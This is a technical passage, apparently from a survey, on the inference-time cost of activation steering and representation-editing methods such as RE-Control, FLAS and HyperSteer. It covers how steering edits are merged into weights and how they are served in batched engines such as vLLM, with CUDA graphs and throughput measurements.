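The same reasoning applies to edits inside the attention block. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), by Li, Patel and colleagues, is an early example of steering a model towards truthful answers. It adds fixed vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of an attention block that work in parallel. The block then joins the outputs of its heads into one vector z and multiplies this by an output matrix W_O. If c contains the added vectors, with zeros for the heads that the method leaves alone, then:

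W_O(z + c) = W_O z + W_O c

The last term is constant, so if the edit applies at every position, the operator can precompute the combined effect of all the edited heads in a layer and store it as one bias vector.

Once the model is running, this kind of edit is no different from fine-tuning, because a bias is a weight and training could have produced the same numbers. BiPO, for instance, trains its fixed vector by gradient descent, which could equally be described as fine-tuning a single bias. The two methods still differ in how the operator finds the numbers and in how well the result works, but not in latency.

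One small difference remains in favour of the vector. Changing its strength means rewriting only 8,192 numbers, without reloading the model.

### Removing a direction is changing the output matrices

Suppose the operator wants to remove a direction r from the hidden states, perhaps because the model uses it to represent an unwanted behaviour. Removing it means multiplying each hidden state by P = I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and r has length 1. A thorough edit does this after the initial token lookup and after every attention and feed-forward block.

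The operator can get the same result by changing the matrices that write to the hidden state. Assume that x no longer has any component along r, so that Px = x. The next block adds Wa, and the edit then removes r from the sum:

P(x + Wa) = Px + PWa = x + (PW)a

The operator can therefore replace W with PW and skip the edit. The new hidden state again has no component along r, so the same replacement works in every later block. For this to hold from the first block, the operator also has to remove the component along r from the initial token vectors and from any biases in these blocks.

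Building these edits into the weights saves more time than writing a single vector into a bias. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with two blocks each, so the version with hooks needs 161 edits per token, including the one at the start, while the version with changed weights needs none. If each edit delayed the GPU by 10 microseconds, the total would be 1.6 milliseconds, or almost 3% of the 61 milliseconds measured in the Llama test.

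However, the operator has to change far more numbers. The matrices that write to the hidden state contain about 25 billion of this model's 70 billion weights, including the token table. There is a compact way to store the change, because:

PW = W − r(rᵀW)

The correction is a column vector times a row vector, which is the form of a rank-1 LoRA adapter. The adapters for all 160 blocks contain about 4.3 million numbers in total and take up less than 9 MB. The operator can merge them into the weights or serve them separately, as with any trained adapter.

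An added vector doesn't fit into a LoRA adapter in this way. The adapter's output BAx scales with its input x, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount whatever the input. An inference engine that supports adapters but not extra biases could therefore remove a direction, as long as it can also correct the token embedding table, but it couldn't exactly reproduce a steering vector.

### Edits that the weights cannot hold

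Using this equivalence in practice depends on the model's design and the engine that runs it. Many recent models, including the Llama family, have no bias where a steering vector would go. A missing bias is the same as a bias of zero, so the vector can still be added as a bias, but the engine must be able to load the new numbers and add them. If it accepts only the standard list of weights for each model, the operator has to modify the engine's code. The change is small, but someone then has to maintain the modified engine through every update.

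Normalisation can also complicate both derivations. In most models it acts on the input of a block, which affects neither. Gemma-2 also normalises each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, and Jin and colleagues had to account for this difference when they moved their method from Gemma-2 to Qwen3. A bias stored before this step would be rescaled by a different amount for each token, so it would no longer add a fixed vector. The operator would have to add the vector after the normalisation, where Gemma-2 has no bias. Removing a direction has a similar problem, because changing the matrix also changes the factor by which the model rescales the rest of the block's output.

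A more basic problem prevents some edits from being merged into the weights. An operator who removes a direction r at only one layer wants earlier layers to keep using it. But most of the hidden state reaches the next layer by plain addition, without passing through a matrix that could hold the change. Projecting r out of all the output matrices would be a much broader edit. COAST's matrix has the same limitation when it acts at one layer, so a server would have to perform the multiplication as an extra operation. An added vector avoids the problem because the layer's output is already a sum.

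Edits that apply only to some positions don't fit into the weights either. A bias acts on every token, including those in the prompt, but many researchers steer only the answer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares both versions on models with a system prompt that tells them to be dishonest or dismissive. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion:

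| Model and trait | No edit | Vector on the answer only | Vector on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, honesty | 24 | 38 | 75 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, compassion | 25 | 62 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, honesty | 31 | 45 | 80 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, compassion | 20 | 60 | 71 |

The edit worked better in all four cases when it covered all tokens, which is the version a bias can reproduce. The researchers suggest that editing the prompt's hidden states weakens the malicious instructions before the model starts to answer. That advantage may not hold for an operator whose prompts are harmless. On Llama, the answers were also slightly less coherent when the edit covered all tokens, with coherence scores of 89 instead of 91 for honesty and 87 instead of 93 for compassion.

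A bias also can't respond to what the model is reading. In the same experiments, one of the edits that checks each hidden state first computes its component ρ along the steering direction v̂, a vector of length 1. If ρ is below a threshold m, the edit raises it to a target s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, and h′ = h otherwise

Both the decision to make the change and its size depend on h, so a constant can't reproduce the edit. The Llama timings show that this flexibility doesn't have to be slow, because the check needs only one dot product and a comparison.

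FineSteer, the method of Weng and colleagues, computes a gate g and a vector v once for each query. The gate is close to 1 for queries that need steering and close to 0 for others. FineSteer then adds λgv to the hidden state of every token, where λ is the overall strength. After the initial calculation, each token needs only an addition, as with any fixed edit. But the operator can't store the edit in the weights, because the next query may need a different vector or none.

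A single bias also cannot serve both a customer who wants a formal tone and one who wants a friendly tone. The operator could run two copies of the model, which for Llama-3.3-70B means another 141 GB of memory. The operator could instead keep the original weights and store one vector per customer. A thousand vectors would take up 16 MB, although the server would then have to match each vector to the right request when it processes several requests together.

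## The cost of computing a new edit for each token

A fixed edit takes one addition per token because the operator has chosen the vector in advance. RE-Control computes a new vector for every token, which made generation between 42% and 188% slower in tests by Kong and colleagues, depending on the model and dataset. Other methods compute the edit once per request. An operator can also try to train the edited behaviour into the weights, which removes the delay entirely.

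### How RE-Control finds an edit

RE-Control's value function V has to judge hidden states halfway through an answer, but the reward model only scores complete answers. Kong and colleagues solve this with the Bellman equation from control theory, which sets the value of a state equal to the average value of the state that follows it. During training, the target for state s_t is:

target = r if token t ends the answer, and V(s_{t+1}) otherwise

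Here r is the reward for the whole answer. Training reduces the squared difference between V(s_t) and its target. At first, real rewards affect only the predictions for final tokens, but over many passes their effect spreads back towards the start of each answer.

The training answers all come from the unedited model, so V predicts the reward the model would get if nobody edited it from that point on. A full control algorithm would sample answers from the edited model, retrain V on them and repeat. Kong and colleagues stop after one round because they want to keep the edited states close to the original ones.

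To generate a token, the model first runs all its layers as usual and produces a final hidden state o_t. RE-Control then does the following:

1. Set the edit u_t to zero.
2. Compute the gradient of V at o_t + u_t, which is the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest.
3. Add α times this gradient to u_t, where α is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been n updates.
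5. Convert o_t + u_t into token probabilities and sample the next token.

This procedure has no explicit penalty for a large edit, so only a small α and a limited n keep u_t small.

Kong and colleagues edit only the last layer, so their method needs much less computation than it might otherwise. The gradient passes through V and never through the language model, so each token still needs only one pass through the large network. The token's keys and values are already in the KV cache when the edit happens, so the edit can affect later tokens only by changing which token the model picks now.

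### Counting the operations

For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, the value function has three layers. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) reuses this design and lists two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices followed by a layer that outputs a single number. That makes about 33.6 million weights.

Evaluating V takes two operations per weight, or 67 million. The backward pass takes another 67 million, since it only needs the gradient for the hidden state, not for V's weights. One update therefore takes 134 million operations, about 1% of the 1.4 × 10¹⁰ that a 7-billion-weight model performs per token. Thirty updates per token take 29% of that number.

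Memory traffic gives the same ratio, because each update reads V's weights twice and the language model reads its own weights once per token. By either measure, an ideal implementation would make Vicuna about 30% slower when requests run one at a time.

The measured slowdowns are larger. This table compares them with the operation count for each of the four setups that Kong and colleagues tested:

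| Model and dataset | Layers in V | Updates per token | Added operations | Hours without and with RE-Control | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 3 | 30 | 29% | 0.60, 0.85 | 42% |
| Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | 2 | 200 | 106% | 0.67, 1.93 | 188% |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 2 | 50 | 24% | 0.13, 0.21 | 62% |
| Llama3-8B, SHP | 2 | 30 | 13% | 0.13, 0.21 | 62% |

These times cover a whole set of test prompts, so they also depend on the length of the answers. On Falcon, a fixed steering vector took 0.56 hours, less than the unedited model's 0.67, so the edited answers were probably shorter, or the timings were noisy. The SHP times are rounded to the nearest hundredth of an hour, so the true slowdown could be anywhere from about 52% to 72%. Even so, all four slowdowns are well above what the operation count would suggest.

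### Why the updates take so long

The updates have to run one after another, because each gradient depends on the hidden state produced by the previous update. Each update also involves too little computation to make good use of a GPU, which is fast when it can do a lot of work in parallel.

A rough calculation shows how much time this wastes. If the HH-RLHF timings cover all 8,550 test prompts in batches of 30, and every batch runs to the limit of 128 tokens, the model performs about 36,500 decode steps. RE-Control adds 900 seconds, or 25 milliseconds per step and 0.8 milliseconds per update, but an A100 could read V's weights twice in about 0.06 milliseconds.

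Most of the remaining time is probably spent launching GPU operations, as with hooks, because each update consists of around twenty small ones. Merging these operations or recording them for replay might bring the slowdown close to the 30% predicted from the operation count.

Without this work, the overhead could be higher in production than in the paper. On the same assumptions, unedited Vicuna took 59 milliseconds per decode step, which is slow for a model of its size. A well-tuned server might take 15 milliseconds. If the updates still took 25 milliseconds, the overhead would rise from 42% to about 165%.

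### The effect of batch size

Kong and colleagues write that the difference between RE-Control and the base model becomes negligible at a batch size of 32. Their own table says otherwise, since it gives slowdowns of 42% to 188% and they describe it as measured at that batch size. (Their appendix lists batches of 30 for Vicuna and 60 for Falcon on HH-RLHF, so the exact setting is unclear.)

Both statements make sense if "negligible" refers to the absolute difference. Launching an update takes about as long for one request as for thirty. At 25 milliseconds per token, RE-Control would add 7.5 hours to the HH-RLHF test if the prompts ran one at a time, but it adds 15 minutes in batches of 30. The 15-minute gap would be hard to see on a graph that covers both.

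But batching also speeds up the unedited model, and if both times shrink by a similar proportion, the ratio between them barely changes. At a 42% slowdown, an operator who needs ten GPUs for the unedited model would need about fourteen for RE-Control, however small the delay per answer.

### Compared with controlled decoding

RE-Control seems to take much less compute than controlled decoding, which changes the choice of token without editing any hidden states. At every step, controlled decoding scores the text that each of a set of likely next tokens would produce, then combines the scores with the model's own probabilities. Kong and colleagues tested one version that scores the candidates with a full reward model and another that uses a value function, called a prefix scorer.

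On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, the reward-model version took 47.43 hours and the prefix scorer took 32.13, compared with 0.85 for RE-Control. With Falcon, the prefix scorer took 48.13 hours, compared with 1.93 for RE-Control. The reward-model version didn't run on Falcon because it requires the reward model to split text into the same tokens as the language model.

A large difference is unsurprising. Kong and colleagues used ten candidates per token, so the reward model has to process ten possible continuations for each token of the answer. Even the prefix scorer needs the language model's hidden state for each candidate, so the language model has to process every candidate.

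Unlike RE-Control, the reward-model version also couldn't process prompts in batches. If perfect batching made it 30 times faster, its running time would fall from 47 hours to about 1.6, roughly twice RE-Control's. Real batching would help less, but the published gap of more than fifty to one clearly comes from the software as well as the algorithm.

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control and controlled decoding without batching. When each method had about 155 minutes of computing time, GPT-4 judged RE-Control's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 75% of the time, compared with 62% for controlled decoding. This is better evidence for RE-Control than the hours in the table, because neither method benefited from batching.

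### When more updates make answers worse

More updates per token improve answers only up to a point. When Kong and colleagues increased the number of updates in RE-Control, its win rate first rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to reward hacking, in which the edit produces states that score highly but don't lead to good text.

This is likely because V is trained only on hidden states from the unedited model, and each update can move the state further from them. Eventually V is making predictions about states unlike any in its training data, and its errors distort the gradient used to update the state.

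Some of the updates may also be redundant. V uses ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. As long as the same units stay active, V is linear and its gradient is constant, so ten small updates move the state exactly as far as one update ten times the size. An operator could check how much the gradient changes over the 30 or 200 updates and try fewer, larger ones. Kong and colleagues found that the reward falls if the steps are too large, which limits this saving.

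Pref-CTRL, the extension by Ashrafi and colleagues, tries to improve V instead. It adds two terms to the training loss. The first teaches V to score people's preferred answer above the rejected one:

−log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

The second penalises the squared difference between V's scores for the model's own answer and the preferred answer, to discourage over-optimisation. All of these scores are for the hidden state at the end of an answer, so the extra training data is modest. The language model only has to read the two reference answers and save one state from each.

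Generation works as in RE-Control, except that Ashrafi and colleagues use 100 updates per token. By the earlier count, these updates add nearly as many operations as the forward pass of a 7-billion-weight model. They don't report timings. If each update took 0.8 milliseconds, the updates would add 80 milliseconds to every decode step, more than Vicuna took in the original tests. The reward peaked at 100 updates and fell with more.

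The improvement in quality depends on which model judges the answers. For Vicuna on SHP, the win rate rose from 66.8% with RE-Control to 73.5% with Pref-CTRL when a Llama model was the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, it rose from 53.5% to 53.7%.

Methods that add less computation per token did about as well in the same paper. CAST, which adds a stored steering vector when the prompt meets a condition, beat Pref-CTRL according to two of three judges on HH-RLHF with Hermes3-8B. DPO with a LoRA adapter, which adds no delay once merged, scored higher than Pref-CTRL in 10 of the 12 comparisons across models, datasets and judges.

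### Searching over whole answers

Other researchers have removed the value function and optimised the edits separately for each prompt, which makes generation far more expensive.

AISP, by Kanai and colleagues, tests random changes to the final hidden states, generating 32 answers in each of 32 rounds. One round took 7.75 seconds with Llama3-8B on an A100, so all 32 would take about four minutes per prompt. Nearly all of this time goes to ordinary generation and scoring, since producing and scoring 32 answers without AISP's adjustments took 7.68 seconds.

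The search raises the reward. For Vicuna on SHP, RE-Control averaged −5.67 and AISP −1.46. But generating 1,024 answers and keeping the best one, known as best-of-N, reached −1.78. GPT-4 rated AISP's answer better in 35.3% of comparisons and the best-of-N answer better in 34.3%, with the rest tied, so AISP's higher reward made little difference to GPT-4's ratings. Best-of-N can also generate its answers in parallel on many GPUs, while AISP has to finish each round before starting the next.

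Kanai and colleagues reduce the waiting by processing several prompts at once, with fewer answers for each. With four prompts and eight answers per round, the method took 9.35 seconds per prompt, compared with 6.83 for best-of-N with 32 answers. Grouping prompts of similar length cut the method's time to 7.38 seconds, because long prompts no longer delayed short ones.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, replace AISP's random search with estimated gradients. Their method, MISVO, keeps one vector u_t for each position in the answer. In every round it samples K answers, works out which tokens tended to appear in the better ones, and updates each vector:

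u_t ← u_t + η(g_t − λF_t u_t)

Here g_t is the estimated direction of higher reward, η is the step size and λ sets the penalty's strength. The matrix F_t measures how much a change in each direction alters the token probabilities. The penalty applies to an edit's effect rather than its length, because two edits of equal length can affect the text very differently.

The amount of extra computation depends heavily on the implementation. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, building the matrix F_t from one set of token probabilities takes about 4 × 10¹² operations, roughly 270 times as many as an 8-billion-weight model performs for one token. Multiplying F_t by a vector without building the matrix takes about 2 × 10⁹ operations. With either method, N rounds of K answers require generating and scoring NK complete answers.

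Both searches also have to finish whole answers before choosing one, so a chat user sees nothing until the end. RE-Control slows every token but can still show each one as soon as it is ready.

### Computing the edit from the prompt

HyperSteer and FLAS both avoid this repeated optimisation. HyperSteer runs its large network once, during prefill, while FLAS runs its much smaller block three times for every token.

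The timings by Jin and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B-IT follow the same pattern as their results for the 2-billion-weight version:

| Method | Prefill | Time per generated token | Overhead for a 128-token answer | Score on new concepts (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 57.0 ms | 57.2 ms | none | not given |
| HyperSteer | 182.3 ms | 57.9 ms | 3% | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 93.6 ms | 79.5 ms | 39% | 1.113 |

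HyperSteer made prefill 3.2 times slower on the larger model and 3.54 times slower on the smaller one. FLAS made decode 1.39 times slower on the larger model and 1.52 times slower on the smaller one. HyperSteer also permanently takes up extra memory, because the server has to hold a second network of 9.17 billion weights.

FLAS scores higher than HyperSteer, but on this model asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.091. FLAS scored 0.022 higher than prompting and increased decode time by 39%. On the smaller model the gain over prompting was much larger, from 0.762 to 1.015.

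As with RE-Control, the operation count underestimates the delay. Three passes through FLAS's block on the 2-billion-weight model take about 11% as many operations as the model itself, but generation took 52% longer. Each pass took about 5.9 milliseconds, compared with an average of 1.3 milliseconds for each of the model's own 26 layers, although Jin and colleagues describe the block as equivalent to one extra layer. They expect standard optimisations to reduce the overhead on the larger model to 18–22%.

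An operator could also run fewer steps. On new concepts, FLAS with the smaller model scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two, 1.015 with three, and 1.020 with ten. The difference between three and ten steps could easily be chance. If each step adds the same delay, one step would slow generation by about 17% and ten by 173%.

FLAS needs only three steps partly because the language model generates from the edited state during training, so the block learns to produce the right text in that many steps. RE-Control's value function is trained only to predict rewards, not to reach a better state within a fixed number of updates.

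### Edits that run the model twice

Some edits need more than one pass through the language model. A method might compare the token probabilities with and without the edit and weaken the edit if they differ too much. The second pass doubles the arithmetic, but the effect on speed depends on whether the two passes can run at the same time.

If the edited and unedited versions can run at the same time, the server treats them as two requests in one batch and reads the weights once for both. An edit in a middle layer changes the keys and values in the layers above it, so each version may need its own KV cache. For LLaMA 2-13B with 8,192 tokens of context, the weights take up 26 GB and each cache takes up 6.7 GB. Running both versions of one request increases the data read per step from 32.7 to 39.4 GB, or 20%. With eight requests, the increase is 67%, because the caches account for most of the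 data read.

A method that waits for the first result before choosing the second edit loses this advantage, so each retry takes another full decode step. If half of all tokens needed one retry, generation would take 50% longer.

Choosing the best layer for each prompt can also be slow. Each test of an edit at a different layer requires recomputing all the layers above it. Testing all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B takes about as much computation as 20 full passes over the prompt. At 57 milliseconds per pass, the user would wait more than a second for the first token. An operator can avoid this delay by ranking the layers once on sample prompts and reusing the result, although the chosen layer may not be the best one for every prompt.

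### Training the edited behaviour into the weights

An operator can also use a compute-heavy edit to produce training data. The edited model answers a set of prompts, and the operator then fine-tunes an unedited copy to give the same answers. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. If the operator trains a LoRA adapter and merges it into the copy's weights, the copy runs without the edit's extra computation for each token.

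At the speed Kong and colleagues measured, RE-Control would take about an hour to generate 10,000 answers with Vicuna. Training a LoRA adapter on those answers would take about four minutes at 400 trillion operations per second, assuming 200-token prompts and 128-token answers. Kong and colleagues did not test this kind of training, so it isn't clear how much of RE-Control's improvement the adapter would retain.

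The copy can learn more from each answer if it sees the edited model's full token probabilities p_edit as well as the sampled text. Training then minimises, at each position:

−Σ p_edit(y) log p_copy(y)

where the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. RE-Control makes these probabilities easy to store. They depend only on o_t + u_t and the model's fixed output matrix, so the operator can save the edited hidden state and recompute them later. For 10,000 answers of 128 tokens, this takes about 10.5 GB.

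Distillation also lets the operator remove failures before they reach users. A reward model or a person can check the answers and discard any that the edit damaged. When RE-Control runs live, users see the damaged answers unless the server checks each one first.

A smaller change would keep the edit but replace the search with a small network trained to predict the final edit. This is possible because u_t depends only on o_t for a given value function, step size and number of updates. The operator could then run the network once per token instead of calculating 30 or 200 gradients. FLAS's lower score with a single step suggests that this could lose some quality, but the operator could still change the edit's strength during generation. A merged adapter's strength is fixed during training, and changing it requires generating new answers and training again.

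Distilling RE-Control is worthwhile only if its answers are better than the data the operator already has. The operator can use the same preference data to train a model directly with DPO, which did better than both RE-Control and Pref-CTRL in most of Ashrafi and colleagues' comparisons. Distillation makes more sense when the operator has a reward model or a working edit but few good examples to train on.

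## Edits and adapters in batched serving

Most of the timings so far come from single requests, or from batches in which every prompt got the same edit. A production server mixes requests from many customers, and continuous batching sends all their tokens through the model in one forward pass, so an edit for one customer must apply only to that customer's tokens. Doing this inside an optimised serving engine reduces throughput by a few percent, while leaving the engine for a simpler tool can reduce it by more than 90%.

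### Finding the right tokens

vLLM is a widely used open-source engine for serving language models. At each step it joins the tokens of all active requests into one table of numbers with a row per token, as Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI*, which introduces a system for running edits and monitors inside vLLM.

Suppose request A has just arrived with a 200-token prompt, while B and C are each generating their next token. The table has 202 rows. The first 200 belong to A, whose customer wants a formal tone, so these rows need one vector at layer 26. The next row belongs to B and needs a different vector at layer 20, at twice the strength. The last row belongs to C, which needs no edit. One step later, A has a single row, B may have finished, and a new request may have taken its place.

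vLLM-Lens, a plugin for vLLM, handles this with information the engine already keeps. The customer sends the steering vector along with the request, and specifies the layers, the strength and, if needed, the token positions. The plugin passes the vector to the processes that run the GPUs. During each forward pass it looks up where each request's tokens begin and which request they belong to. When the pass reaches a chosen layer, a hook adds the vector to that request's rows only.

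Large models' weights are often split across several GPUs, which complicates editing. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds part of every large matrix and computes part of each block's output. The GPUs then add up their parts, so each has a full copy of the same hidden state. vLLM-Lens edits every copy, because editing only one would make the GPUs continue from different hidden states. If it added the vector on each of four GPUs before they combined their parts, the total would contain the vector four times.

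Even within one GPU, a hook can easily edit the wrong values, because vLLM stores a layer's hidden state as two tensors whose sum is the actual state. *VERS* (2026), which introduces a method for steering reasoning models, therefore applies its edit to the sum. A plain steering vector v can be added to either tensor, since the sum changes by v either way. But an edit that removes a direction, or compares the hidden state with a threshold, gives a wrong result if it uses only one tensor.

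Editing the rows of each request separately also takes a separate GPU operation per request. If each operation takes ten microseconds to launch, 100 requests add a millisecond at one layer, or 80 milliseconds if the server edits all the layers of an 80-layer model. A server can avoid this by storing all the vectors in a table V and recording, for each token i, a strength α_i and the number k_i of its vector:

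h_i′ = h_i + α_i V[k_i]

Tokens without an edit get a strength of zero, so one operation per layer covers the whole batch. With 100 tokens and 8,192 numbers per hidden state, the operation reads 1.6 MB of vectors, which takes an H100 about half a microsecond.

### Why hooks conflict with CUDA graphs

Launching GPU operations is slow enough that serving engines try to avoid it for the model itself. A model with 32 layers and a dozen operations per layer needs nearly 400 launches per step. At ten microseconds each, the launches take about four milliseconds, as long as two A100s take to read the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

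NVIDIA's solution is the CUDA graph, a recording of a sequence of GPU operations. When vLLM starts, it runs the model on dummy input and records every operation. During serving, the CPU issues a single command, and the GPU replays the recording. vLLM needs a separate recording for each batch size. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's start-up time, found that recording Llama2-7B took 0.33 seconds for three batch sizes and 1.8 seconds for 60. According to its guide, vLLM makes these recordings unless the operator turns them off with the `enforce-eager` setting.

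A recording contains only GPU operations, with fixed table sizes and memory addresses. A hook is Python code running on the CPU, so replay skips it. If an operator attaches a hook after vLLM has made its recordings, customers may get unedited answers without any error message. If the hook is already attached during recording, the GPU may replay the hook's additions, but it will apply them to the same rows each time, regardless of which requests now occupy those rows.

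Hooks also interfere with compilers, which speed up a model by merging neighbouring operations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains that to give a hook access to a hidden state, the GPU has to write it to memory in the model's storage format, even if a merged operation would have kept it on the chip at higher precision. The extra rounding can slightly change the model's output even if the hook doesn't edit anything. In the paper's tests on Qwen3-0.6B, most hook positions left the output identical to the last bit, but a few did not. To measure what an edit does, an operator should therefore compare it with the same server running an edit of strength zero, as well as with the unmodified model.

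Engines avoid the conflict in three ways. The simplest is eager mode, in which Python launches every operation individually and hooks work normally. The second is to split the recording at each edited layer and run the edit in Python between replaying the pieces. The third is to write the edit as a GPU operation and include it in the recording.

OrigaMI takes the third approach. At start-up, it puts the operations for every available edit into the graph, along with a small block of memory that holds one bit for each combination of request and edit. Before each step, the server updates the bits to match the current batch. Each edit's operation reads its bits and changes only the rows of requests that use that edit. The recording stays the same because the server changes only the memory's contents, not its address.

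The same approach works for edits that depend on the hidden state. In one of Blum and colleagues' examples, the model should refuse a request if its hidden state at layer 12 is similar enough to a stored vector. An operation at layer 12 computes the similarity for each token and writes the result to GPU memory. Operations at layers 15 to 23 read the result and add a refusal vector where needed. The CPU isn't involved, so the GPU doesn't have to wait for it.

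IBM's plugin for vLLM has changed in the same direction. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that includes the steering operation in the CUDA graph by default. Ordinary PyTorch hooks are still available but run only in eager mode. Customers can override the steering method, strength, layers and vector for each request. Ko and colleagues describe the remaining slowdown as small but don't give a figure.

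### How much throughput the edit costs

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown from steering in EasySteer, a system they built on vLLM. They ran a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics problems using a single A6000 GPU. They set all the steering vectors to zero, so the server still performed every addition but the answers stayed the same length and the speeds could be compared.

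| Edit | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 tokens/s | 10,248 tokens/s | 7,562 tokens/s |
| One layer | 58.6 (−14%) | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) |
| All 28 layers | 56.8 (−16%) | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 52.3 (−23%) | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) |

The slowdown is smallest for long answers in large batches, where the time to launch the edit is spread over many tokens. The worst case was three vectors applied to a single short answer, which ran 34% slower. For one long answer, editing a single layer slowed generation almost as much as editing all 28. Most of that delay must come from work that EasySteer does once per step, such as preparing the edit, rather than from adding the vectors.

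These percentages probably understate the edit's overhead, because the unedited model was already slow. It took 14.7 milliseconds per token for a single request, although an A6000 can read the model's weights in four to five milliseconds. A gap of that size is typical of a server that launches every operation from Python. If the baseline ran without CUDA graphs, the comparison leaves out the speed an operator loses by turning them off.

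Blum and colleagues supplied the missing comparison when they tested several tools on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each against vLLM with CUDA graphs switched on:

| How the edit runs | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| OrigaMI, inside the graph | at most 6% |
| EasySteer, inside the graph | similar to OrigaMI |
| EasySteer, between pieces of the graph | up to 39% |
| EasySteer, eager mode | 56–82% |
| NNsight and TransformerLens (research tools) | 85–99.8% |

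Blum and colleagues tested their own system against its competitors, and the rows do not all use the same edits. The eager-mode figures come from four published steering methods, while the others come from basic operations at one layer or at all layers. But EasySteer appears three times, and the difference between its fastest and slowest modes is far too large to come from the choice of edit. Its fast mode supports adding a single vector, but not conditional edits.

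OrigaMI's own overhead averaged 1.84% across nine applications and four models with 8 to 123 billion weights. Most of the nine applications change the model's internal values, while two only read them. Blum and colleagues sent 250 prompts as fast as the server would accept them, so the figures are for a busy server. An edit at every layer added the most overhead. With six applications active at once, throughput fell by 9.7%, and it returned to normal when they switched all six off.

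Steering without a serving engine lowers throughput even further. Xu and colleagues compared EasySteer, which runs on vLLM, with pyreft and repeng, two older steering tools that run on the general-purpose library Hugging Face Transformers. With long answers and edits at all layers, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, 10.8 times as many as pyreft (653) and 22.3 times as many as repeng (317). For one request at a time, it was only 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng, so most of the advantage comes from vLLM's ability to keep a large batch running. pyreft and repeng used fixed batches, which finish only when their longest answer does.

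An operator who moved from unedited vLLM to repeng would therefore lose 96% of the server's throughput, while the same edit in EasySteer reduces it by 6%. *vLLM.hook* (Ko and Chen, 2026), which presents an earlier version of IBM's plugin, reports a similar gap. Its steering demonstration on Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, took 25.1 seconds with Hugging Face. With vLLM it took about 2.7 seconds, with or without steering. A high overhead for activation editing may therefore come mostly from the research software, which is worth checking before rejecting the method.

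### Reading activations is a different task

Some of the overheads that developers report for this kind of software come from reading activations rather than from changing them to steer the model. In its developers' benchmark, vLLM-Lens ran about 20% slower than plain vLLM while saving one layer's hidden states for every token. Yu and colleagues report an overhead of 0.4–6.8% for their system DMI-Lib, which copies activations out of a running model without changing them.

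Reading activations and steering them are slow for different reasons. A reading tool has to move activations from the GPU to the computer's main memory. Saving them from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 262 kilobytes per token, or about 1.8 GB per second on a server that processes 7,000 tokens per second. A steering vector for one layer takes up 8 kilobytes and can stay on the GPU.

An edit has to finish before the next layer can start, while a tool that only reads activations can copy them in the background. DMI-Lib gets most of its speed this way. It quickly copies them within the GPU's memory, lets the model continue and transfers the copy later. Yu and colleagues also tested version 0 of vLLM Hook, which made the model wait for every transfer and prevented CUDA graphs from running. Even at one request per second, the first token took 152–252 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 12–34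 milliseconds for plain vLLM.

An operator who steers a model towards honesty may also want to record how strongly the hidden states point in that direction. The GPU can compute this as a single number per token before copying anything, which reduces the copy from 262 kilobytes to a few bytes.

### Expensive edits in a shared batch

A large edit takes up GPU memory that the KV cache could use. Blum and colleagues ran five sparse autoencoders alongside Llama-3.1-70B on four A100s, where the autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. Switching off the autoencoders' computation raised the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving their memory back to the KV cache raised it by another 20%, because the server could then work on about 50 requests at once instead of 35.

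These autoencoders only read the hidden states, but an edit that needs the full encoder would use just as much memory. HyperSteer's second network for Gemma-2-9B would take 18 GB that the server could otherwise use for caches. RE-Control's value function takes only 67 MB, which is negligible.

Time is a greater problem for RE-Control, because the server cannot start the next step until it has sampled a token for every request in the batch. If one of 64 requests uses RE-Control, the other 63 have to wait for its 30 updates. By the earlier estimate these take 25 milliseconds, so a step that normally takes 15 milliseconds would take 40 for all 64 requests.

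Even rare use would slow such a server considerably. If 1% of requests use RE-Control and arrive at random, a batch of 64 contains at least one of them 47% of the time. The average step then takes 27 milliseconds instead of 15, so all customers get their text at little more than half the usual speed. The operator could send these requests to a separate server, but its batches would be smaller, so each read of the model's weights would serve fewer users.

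RE-Control also needs gradients, and Ko and Chen list backpropagation to internal states among the operations that vLLM supports poorly or not at all. For RE-Control's small value function, an engineer can avoid the automatic gradient software. Leaving out the bias terms, a three-layer version computes V(h) = w·ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁h)), and its gradient is:

∇V(h) = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ w

D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a one for each active unit and a zero for each inactive one. The search uses ordinary matrix products and a fixed number of updates, so an engine could record all of it in a CUDA graph. Kong and colleagues did not test RE-Control in this kind of engine.

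### What vLLM and SGLang support

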